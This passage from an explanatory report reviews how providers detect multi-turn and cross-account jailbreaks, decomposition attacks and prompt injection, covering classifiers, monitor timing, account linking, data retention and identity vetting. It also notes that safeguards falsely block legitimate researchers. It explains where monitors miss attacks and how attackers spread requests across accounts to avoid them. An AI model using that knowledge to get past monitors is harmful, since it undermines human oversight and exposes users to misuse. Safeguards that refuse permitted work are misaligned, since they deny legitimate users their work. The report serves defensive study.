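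Longer reasoning was a poor use of the same money. Monitors told to reason step by step before giving a score wrote 38 to 113 times as much text, but AUC rose by only 0.01 to 0.04 on one model and fell slightly on the other.

Repeated checking also produces more false alarms. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless conversations each time it checks. Over 20 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

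1 − (1 − 0.005)²⁰ ≈ 0.095

or 9.5%. The same formula describes an attacker who retries, except that here each new attempt is another chance for the defender to make a mistake. To keep the total at 1%, the monitor would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05% per check.

In practice, the checks are not independent, because each one rereads most of the text from the one before. If the monitor always made its mistakes on the same few conversations, the overall error rate would stay near 0.5%. The true rate is probably between 0.5% and 9.5%, and a provider can measure it only by testing the monitor on complete conversations.

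Pramod and colleagues count a harmless transcript as a false alarm if the monitor flags it at any point. Their limit of 10% per transcript would therefore allow a false alarm rate of only about 0.5% per check over 20 independent checks.

### Classifiers and rules built for conversations

A smaller program trained to judge conversations can avoid rereading them word by word. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) built a two-stage classifier, described in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*. The first stage turns each message into a list of numbers that summarises it. The second compares the summaries in order and can look back at particular words when a summary is not enough.

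Processing each message separately first saves computation because language models compare every token with every other. A conversation of 24 messages with 256 tokens each has 6,144 tokens, or about 38 million pairs. Processing the messages separately reduces this to about 1.6 million pairs, and the second stage adds relatively little computation.

The researchers, who work at the security company Zscaler, tested the classifier on 14,038 conversations, 42% of them jailbreaks. They report an F1 score of 0.94. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged conversations that really are harmful:

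F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The classifier had a precision of 95.9%, a recall of 92.1% and a false-positive rate of 2.8%. F1 falls sharply if precision or recall is low, so a monitor can't score well by flagging everything or almost nothing. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.87 on the same test, with a recall of 78.3% and a false-positive rate of 5.8%.

F1 is a poor guide to performance in ordinary use, because precision depends on how common jailbreaks are. If only one conversation in a thousand were a jailbreak, the same classifier would have a precision of 3% and an F1 score of 0.06.

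The comparison with Claude also gives the classifier an advantage. Hu and colleagues trained it on nearly 100,000 conversations, and the harmless ones came largely from the same public collections as those in the test. They removed duplicates, but the harmless conversations in the two sets were still similar in style. Only about 4% of the jailbreaks in the training set were decomposition attacks, so the result is mainly evidence about escalation and other forms of persuasion.

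The order of the messages seems to matter. When the researchers replaced the second stage with a simple average of the message summaries, recall fell to 75.6% and the false-positive rate rose to 4.6%.

SpecGuard uses explicit rules about the order of events instead of a trained classifier. It records 15 kinds of observable fact about each exchange, such as whether the user has stated a harmful objective, whether the user has asked the model to continue, and whether the reply gives specific detail or refuses. Ten rules define which combinations count as a violation. Li and colleagues write the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences. One of them is, in slightly simplified form,

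**F**(harmful objective and **X**(request to continue and substantive help))

**F** means "at some point" and **X** means "in the next exchange". The rule therefore matches a conversation in which the user states a harmful objective, then asks the model to continue, and the model provides substantive help. Four rules apply to a single exchange, and six connect one exchange to the next. In live use, SpecGuard checks the rules before releasing each reply.

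The table gives F1 scores on three sets of conversations. The guard models judged each exchange separately, and the researchers counted a conversation as flagged if any exchange in it was flagged.

| Test set | Best of four guard models | SpecGuard, four single-exchange rules | SpecGuard, all ten rules | False-positive rate, all ten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 0.759 | 0.975 | 0.981 | 2.8% |
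| SafeDialBench, English | 0.652 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 10.7% |
| SafeMTData | 0.717 | 0.877 | 0.939 | 3.6% |

Across the three sets, the rules about order caught 381 more harmful conversations, with only 20 more false alarms. But SpecGuard had most of its lead over the guard models with just the four rules that ignore order, so that lead must come mainly from how it detects harm within one exchange.

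The guard models' default thresholds also explain part of the gap. ShieldGemma caught only 9.5% of the harmful English conversations, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. Yet its AUC was 0.90, not far below SpecGuard's 0.94. It therefore ranked conversations fairly well and would have caught many more at a looser threshold.

SpecGuard's main advantage may be that people can check its decisions. Each alarm identifies the rule, the exchanges and the words that triggered it. The program also runs on an ordinary processor and took about 14 milliseconds per exchange. It recognises facts with a fixed set of 52 text matchers and a few others that relate one piece of evidence to another. Li and colleagues prove that the program applies its rules correctly to the recorded facts, but not that the matchers record the right facts. Since the rules depend on recognisable signs of a harmful objective, the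 method seems better suited to escalation than to decomposition, where the user may never reveal that objective.

### Testing against real harmless conversations

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Masoudi et al., 2026) shows how much a detector's score can depend on the harmless conversations used to test it. The paper adapts GradSafe, a detector for single prompts. GradSafe calculates how a model's parameters would have to change to make the model more likely to comply with a prompt. Harmful prompts tend to produce changes in a similar direction, so GradSafe measures how closely the change for a new prompt matches that direction.

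The researchers applied the detector to groups of consecutive user messages and scored each conversation by its highest-scoring group. They tested it on 537 successful human-written attacks published by Li, Han and colleagues. The AUC was 0.98 against 183 harmless conversations written by a model, mostly short chats about topics like cooking and travel. It was 0.76 against 2,000 real conversations from a public collection called WildChat, matched to the attacks in length. A threshold chosen on the model-written conversations flagged more than 90% of the real ones.

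WildChat is known to contain jailbreaks, so some of the real conversations may have been attacks, but hardly enough to explain a rate of 90%. Taking the highest score in a conversation also gives longer conversations more chances of a false alarm, as in the arithmetic above. Most of the artificial conversations had only two turns, so they would have hidden this problem.

On real traffic, the detector did best with one message at a time, and its accuracy fell as the groups of messages grew longer. Sheta and Masoudi think that harmless messages diluted the signal from harmful ones. This is consistent with the gains that Pramod and colleagues found, because their monitors were language models that could work out how the messages related. A detector designed for single prompts doesn't gain that ability from more text. With Qwen2.5-7B as the guarded model, however, the detector did best with the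 full history, though it barely beat chance.

Given these results, the harmless conversations in a test matter as much as the attacks. Anthropic set the threshold for its exchange classifier to allow refusals in 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The classifier from Hu and colleagues was also tested on real conversations, including some from WildChat, while Pramod and colleagues used artificial ones.

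### When the alarm comes

An alarm is less useful if it comes after the harm, but it can also come too early, before the user has done anything that would justify stopping the conversation. DecomposedHarm gives a monitor full credit for any alarm up to the point where the harmful goal becomes achievable, even one on the first request. Pramod and colleagues built their test to measure timing more strictly.

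Their benchmark contains about 6,200 agent transcripts. Of these, 1,165 come from the agent tasks in DecomposedHarm, half harmful and half harmless, and 582 more are harmful tasks with harmless requests mixed in. Another 2,828 involve prompt injection, in which a tool result, such as an email, contains instructions planted by an attacker. The remaining 1,644 are copies of harmful transcripts that end with the agent refusing. Gemma 4, an open model, wrote the agent's side of the split tasks and simulated the results of every tool call. The prompt injection transcripts begin with recorded runs of other models.

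Each harmful transcript has a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself and closes when the agent carries out the overall goal. In one example, the agent drafts a fraudulent email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and sends stolen financial data to the attacker at message 68. A first alarm anywhere from message 25 to message 68 is well timed, so one at message 14 is early and one at message 71 is late. The median window was ten messages long for split tasks and two for prompt injection.

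The table shows results for split tasks with Gemma 4 as the monitor. Recall and timing are the best values each monitor could reach while flagging at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | AUC | Recall | First alarm inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | That action | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole conversation | The overall intent of the tasks | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
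| The whole conversation | The agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotations that another step picks out of the conversation | The quoted evidence | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |
| The user's requests and tool results (a prompt from Chen and colleagues) | The probability of a harmful goal | 0.945 | 94.4% | 13.6% |

The monitor with the highest recall caught 96% of the split tasks, but its first alarm fell inside the window on only 17%. The best timing score was 50%, or 54% when another model, Qwen3.6, was the monitor. Nearly all the badly timed alarms came too early.

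Even these timing scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose each threshold on the same harmless transcripts they used for the test. When they set the thresholds on separate transcripts, as a provider would have to, the best of these monitors' scores fell from 50% to 38%. The intent monitor's score fell from 17% to 4%, and it gave its first alarm early on 89% of harmful transcripts.

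An early alarm can be a sound judgement. Of 21 early alarms that Pramod and colleagues examined, 18 came while the agent was preparing for harm, for example by drafting a forged document. Two came on steps that were already harmful, so the label was probably late, and only one had no harmful content behind it. The intent monitor often raised its alarm on the user's request, one message before the agent agreed to it. When the researchers counted only the monitor's scores on the agent's messages, its timing score rose from 17% to 41%.

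Whether early alarms are a problem depends on how the provider responds to them. If an alarm leads to closer monitoring, an early one is helpful, and the scoring in DecomposedHarm makes sense. If it ends the session, the monitor will also stop people who would never have gone further, which supports the stricter measure. Neither score shows how a provider should respond to preparation, because someone testing their own company's defences may also draft a fraudulent email.

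The choice of what to judge mattered even more for prompt injection. Every transcript there contains the attacker's planted instructions, including those where the agent harmlessly ignores them. The intent monitor reacted to the instructions either way, so its AUC was 0.52, about the same as guessing. Asking the same model to judge the agent's latest action raised the AUC on injection to 0.985 and lowered the AUC on split tasks by only 0.008. Guard models did well on split tasks but less well on injection, with Llama Guard 4 reaching 0.91 and 0.80 respectively.

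The monitors score transcripts from 1 to 10, and some give many harmless transcripts a 10. If 15% of harmless transcripts score 10, no threshold can bring the false-positive rate below 15% without turning the monitor off. With Gemma 4 as the monitor, all four of Chen and colleagues' prompts with worked examples missed the 10% limit on false positives for this reason. At a limit of 2%, only one of the six main combinations of monitor and attack type had a usable threshold. A provider with millions of users would need a rate much lower than 2%.

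The benchmark's timing labels are also uncertain. Claude Opus 5 labelled the message where the harm began in each split task, and when an OpenAI model labelled 40 of the same transcripts, the two chose the same message in 27. Gemma 4 had access to the harmful goal when it wrote the agent's replies, so the agent sometimes acted on the goal before the user had asked for it. The transcripts are fixed, so the results show how monitors handle these attacks but not how they would perform against an attacker trying to avoid detection.

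The transcripts that end in a refusal test whether monitors respond to what the agent does or to how harmful the conversation sounds. Each is identical to a harmful transcript until the agent declines to continue. When the agent refused just before the first harmful action, monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts with most monitor models. Those flags came during the preparation, since the monitors almost never flagged the refusal itself. The intent monitor flagged 82% to 99% of them with nearly every model and usually rated the refusal between 8 and 9.3 out of 10 for maliciousness. It seems to have treated the agent's stated concern about fraud as further evidence of fraud.

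Under the benchmark's definition, all of these are false positives, because the agent never did anything harmful. Reviewing them takes time and prevents no harm. But the user did make the requests, and a provider deciding whether to restrict the account would probably want to know about them.

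## Defences that link requests across sessions and accounts

When an attacker spreads an attack over several sessions, a monitor that reads one conversation at a time never has all the evidence, so the provider first has to link the requests.

The simplest way to link requests is by account. Accounts that share a payment card or belong to one organisation are probably related too. When nothing like this connects two accounts, the provider can still compare their requests, since people working toward the same goal tend to ask related things. Similarity between requests is the least certain link, because two strangers may ask similar questions for another reason, such as taking the same course.

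### Query histories for image classifiers

Researchers tried stateful defences on image classifiers before they tried them on chatbots. An attacker can fool a classifier with an adversarial example, a picture with small changes that make the classifier label it wrongly. If the classifier runs on a company's servers, the attacker can't inspect it and may have to send many slightly different versions of a picture, each of which looks like an ordinary upload, to see how the answers change.

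Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed keeping a history of uploaded images and comparing each new image with the most similar earlier ones. A run of near-duplicates suggests someone is searching for an adversarial example. The same paper introduced attacks to evade such a defence. *Blacklight* (2020) tested the detector and found it caught only a small proportion of an attack's queries, so an attacker with several accounts could continue. Newer defences of this kind did better at first, but Ryan Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that attackers who adapt to them can still succeed.

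Most of the same researchers also studied the limits of the method. A defender has to decide how similar two images must be to count as part of one attack, and usually sets this threshold by trial and error. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper bounds on how many attacks such a defence can detect at a given false-positive rate.

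The problem is probably harder for language models, because the steps of a decomposition attack may have little in common except their purpose, whereas the pictures in an image-based attack are near-copies of each other. A defence that only looks for repetition would miss most of these steps.

### Keeping an account's most suspicious requests

Brown and colleagues, who built the biology benchmark for measuring misuse uplift, also tested a stateful defence for language models. A guard model gives each prompt a suspicion score, and the system keeps up to 30 of the account's highest-scoring prompts, however old they are. When a new prompt arrives, a model reads the stored ones together and labels the user harmful or benign. If the label is harmful, the system refuses the user's later requests.

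The system keeps the most suspicious prompts instead of the most recent ones because a model can read only a limited amount at once. The last 30 prompts from a busy account might cover only a single afternoon.

The AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, a general-purpose model, as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a fine-tuned version of the much smaller Llama Guard 3. Brown and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's better use of the text in its context window. A guard model trained to label one prompt at a time may be poorly suited to judging 30 together. Similarly, the single-prompt detector that Sheta and Masoudi adapted gained little from longer stretches of conversation.

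If the suspicion scores follow bell curves of equal width, these gains would raise the share of harmful users caught at a 1% false-positive rate from about 6% to 21% for Llama 3 70B, and from 9% to 12% for the guard model. The guard model's starting and final figures aren't quite comparable, because the starting figure of 0.76 comes from judging single prompts and the final one from judging users.

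The defence's precision falls as harmful requests become a smaller share of an account's traffic. When that share was a tenth or less, only 13% to 19% of the defence's flags were correct at 90% recall.

Brown and colleagues simulated the users, giving each one 10 to 400 earlier queries and mixing harmful with harmless queries for the harmful users. A real attacker's questions would follow from one another, which might make them easier to connect than a random selection. But real honest customers are more varied than simulated ones, and some have jobs that make them look suspicious.

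The defence needs little storage or computation, since it keeps only 30 prompts per customer and makes one extra call to a model. The provider doesn't have to keep a customer's full history, but the prompts it does keep are probably among those the customer would most want kept private.

### Ninety attackers and 9,999 other accounts

The share of flags that are correct also depends on how rare attackers are. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 100 of them malicious, and an account monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The monitor flags 90 of the malicious accounts and 9,999 of the 999,900 others, so about one flag in 112 is correct.

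These assumptions favour the monitor. At the 21% recall estimated above for Llama 3 70B, it would flag 21 attackers and the same 9,999 others.

If every flag led to an automatic ban, the provider would ban 111 honest customers for each attacker. Because the monitor flags suspicious-looking questions, most of those customers would be people such as toxicologists and security testers, who have good reasons to ask them. For even half of the flags to be correct at 90% recall, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.009%, or one honest account in 11,000.

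It therefore makes more sense to treat a flag as a reason to investigate further. Reviewing all 10,089 accounts by hand for 15 minutes each would take about 2,500 hours. A second automated check could first reduce that number. If it had the same error rates as the first check and its mistakes were independent, it would flag 81 attackers and 100 honest accounts, which one person could review in little more than a week.

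But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a toxicologist's questions look just as suspicious on a second reading. If the second check cleared only 80% of the honest accounts, about 2,000 would remain flagged. The second check would work better with new information, such as the customer's identity and occupation. OpenAI follows this logic by using automated review, then human review, before imposing restrictions, though each further step exposes honest customers' conversations to closer inspection.

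### Linking accounts that seem unrelated

An account's history does little to expose an attacker with many accounts, since each account may contain only a few mildly suspicious requests. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for this case that groups requests by similarity instead of by account.

An ordinary monitor first scores each request. The system then turns the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and adds it to the group of earlier requests with the closest embeddings. If no group is close enough, the request starts a new one. The system keeps the most suspicious requests in each group. A second model reads these together and decides whether to allow the new request, but only if that request is suspicious on its own or the group has collected enough evidence from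 different sessions. Because the system compares each request with the groups instead of with every earlier request, about 99% of traffic has almost no added delay.

The researchers tested the system on hacking exercises that an automated attacker had divided among separate agent sessions. A monitor that read one session at a time caught these attacks about a fifth as often as it caught attacks kept in a single session. The researchers then hid the attacks in recorded harmless traffic, mostly from coding agents.

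| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Linked across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Linked across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary, looser threshold | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Linked across accounts, looser threshold | 85.0% | 4.30% |

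Linking accounts halved the number of harmless conversations refused at the looser threshold and, by the paper's measure, caught attacks about 30% earlier. Brown and colleagues say that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. In the table, the share of attacks caught falls more clearly than the lead over the ordinary monitor, which is roughly ten points at both traffic levels.

Real traffic would be much harder to monitor. A service where one in a hundred conversations was harmful would have a serious problem, and refusing 1.47% of harmless conversations would annoy many users. The test also counts an attack as caught if the monitor refuses any one harmful request, though a single refusal might only slow the attacker down.

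The group also had six people with full access to the system's workings attack it for two months, using 2,985 sessions and 1,159 user names. The system unexpectedly caught repeated jailbreak attempts, because people reuse variations of the same attack even when they switch accounts. It flagged requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, but a longer history within one conversation helped only up to a point. The researchers say that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

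Grouping requests by similarity creates a fairness problem that account histories don't have, since the system may refuse a customer's request partly because of what strangers asked. The test treated hacking exercises as forbidden, but security students use them to learn, and a class doing the same exercise from thirty accounts could look a lot like a coordinated attack.

Anthropic's Clio, which Alex Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024, also groups conversations, but to study usage in aggregate. It sorts millions of conversation snippets into clusters, which can reveal coordinated abuse. Brown and colleagues noted in 2025 that Clio's developers published no figures on how well it detects abuse and that it doesn't deal with individual users. According to the 2026 paper, periodic clustering of this kind is also too slow and expensive to stop an attack in progress. Clio is probably better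 suited to finding a spam operation with hundreds of accounts than one person asking a few careful questions.

### Who keeps the records

A provider can link only the requests it has a record of, so in June 2026 Anthropic began keeping traffic on its strongest models for 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, employees can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can get access, for example after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

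The data retention rule applied to businesses that had previously arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data, and many of them objected. Banks and hospitals have to account for everyone who holds their data, and some employ lawyers whose files are confidential. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic dropped the rule less than three months after introducing it.

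Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* raises a different concern, government visibility. It notes that the 30-day period matches one in a White House order on sharing new models with the government before release, and calls safety monitoring and possible government visibility "adjacent concepts". This is weak evidence that officials can read customers' prompts, since the order concerns access to models. But even without a secret arrangement, customers may worry that stored data is open to legal demands that it would not face if it were deleted.

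Anthropic and OpenAI both responded by trying to separate the analysis of records from access to them. When the logs stay in the customer's cloud, under the customer's encryption keys, Anthropic still runs automated checks over a rolling window of traffic. It sends any flags directly to the customer, whose staff decide whether the problem is real. The company says it designed the system with more than 100 customers.

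This should work well when the customer is honest and the attacker is a rogue employee or someone with a stolen password. The customer knows its staff and can clear false alarms more easily than Anthropic could. It's less reassuring when the customer is the attacker, because the flags then go to the attacker.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks that look for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI receives a signal with the type and severity of the suspected activity, but not the content, and can use it to decide whether to act against the customer. Customers can investigate an alert using their own records and appeal by sending OpenAI the relevant material. A firm that is legally barred from sharing that material could therefore find it hard to appeal successfully.

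Neither announcement explains whether the automated checks can compare one customer's records with another's. If they can't, the new systems would link an attacker's sessions within one organisation but miss an attack spread over several.

OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days by default but promises some customers that it will keep nothing. It reserves the right to withdraw these stricter terms from particular customers, with written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store content that its classifiers flag and have people review it.

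In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that technical guarantees can be stronger than policies alone. Examples include confidential computing, in which the hardware hides data even from the machine's operator, and remote attestation, which lets an outsider check what software the machine is running. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the open problems. Updates are awkward because they change the program that the customer has checked.

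Large businesses obtained these arrangements by negotiating. Individual subscribers have no such option, and Anthropic already kept their conversations before the June rule.

### Identity checks and vetted access

An attacker who loses one account can open another, so defences that use account histories depend on the provider knowing who is behind each account. Brown and colleagues accept this objection to their 2025 defence, but argue that the attacker needs new payment details each time and that the pattern of new accounts may itself look unusual. They suggest that providers could verify their customers, as the law requires banks to do.

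The published cases suggest that attackers can often get new accounts easily. The Iranian user in Anthropic's 2026 report used 16 single-user organisations, and the operator of the life sciences platform returned within days of a ban.

Anthropic has since moved toward checking identities. Techzine reports that a privacy policy in force from 8 July 2026 allows the company to ask users of its Free, Pro and Max plans for a government document and biometric data in "certain circumstances", which the policy doesn't specify. The policy doesn't cover business subscriptions. Techzine suggested a motive unrelated to linking accounts. The US government had just blocked foreign users from Anthropic's newest models, and identity checks might help the company restore access.

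One objection to identity checks is that they remove anonymity. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and violent partners, and some would stop if they had to show a passport first. Anthropic responds by pointing to how it handles the data. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the document and the selfie. Anthropic can look at the records when needed, for instance to decide an appeal, but says it doesn't copy the images or train models on them. This lowers the risk of a leak at Anthropic but doesn't restore anonymity. Identity checks also can't stop an attacker from using someone else's verified account.

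Providers can also use what they know about customers to give some of them broader access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model for vetted security teams and life scientists, who apply through separate verification programmes. The generally available Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. OpenAI made a similar move in April 2026 with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model for verified defenders. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. Under the same programme, OpenAI lets approved defenders use GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals from its classifiers, while still restricting requests that could cause real harm.

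Vetting helps where a vaccine researcher and a weapon-maker ask the same questions, because the provider knows who is asking. It also helps with account monitoring. If half of the 9,999 honest accounts flagged in the example belonged to vetted specialists, reviewers could set those flags aside or judge them by a looser standard.

It's difficult to tell how much work the ordinary safeguards block by mistake. On one test of scientific research by agents, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, and Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The 0.7-point gap is small, but a virologist would probably trigger the safeguards much more often than the average scientist in that test. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it was working to reduce false positives as quickly as it could. Its *Claude Fable 5.2* page links to a later change in Fable 5's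 biology safeguards that "substantially reduces false positives", but the page gives no figure.

Under vetted access, the companies decide who counts as a legitimate researcher. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that Anthropic and OpenAI now help choose which defenders get the strongest tools, in a field where talent, data and infrastructure used to determine who was ahead. A well-known security firm will pass the checks more easily than an independent researcher or a student abroad. OpenAI planned to address this by admitting thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and says it wants to make the tools as widely available as it can while preventing misuse.

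Vetted customers still need monitoring because they can misuse a model or have their passwords stolen. Anthropic keeps Mythos 5.2 data for 30 days by default, but eligible security customers who already had a zero-retention agreement could keep that agreement until the new system was ready. These customers had some of the least restricted access while none of their data was retained, so Anthropic was relying mostly on having chosen the right customers.

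### What companies tell each other

Even perfect linking within one company fails when an attacker combines models from two companies, unless the companies share information. They already do this to some extent through tips, like the one Anthropic received from OpenAI, and published lists of domain names and similar traces. This sharing works best against operations that have already left traces outside the model. A list of domain names would not, for example, help find someone who asked one chatbot about chemistry and another about electronics.

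Sharing the prompts themselves would reveal more, but it would also expose private conversations to companies the customer never dealt with. Sharing lists of banned customers would also make mistakes harder to undo. A toxicologist whom one provider bans by mistake can go to a competitor, but with shared lists that person could lose access to every major service. Providers can reduce this risk by sharing evidence instead of verdicts, so that each recipient has to check the case for itself.
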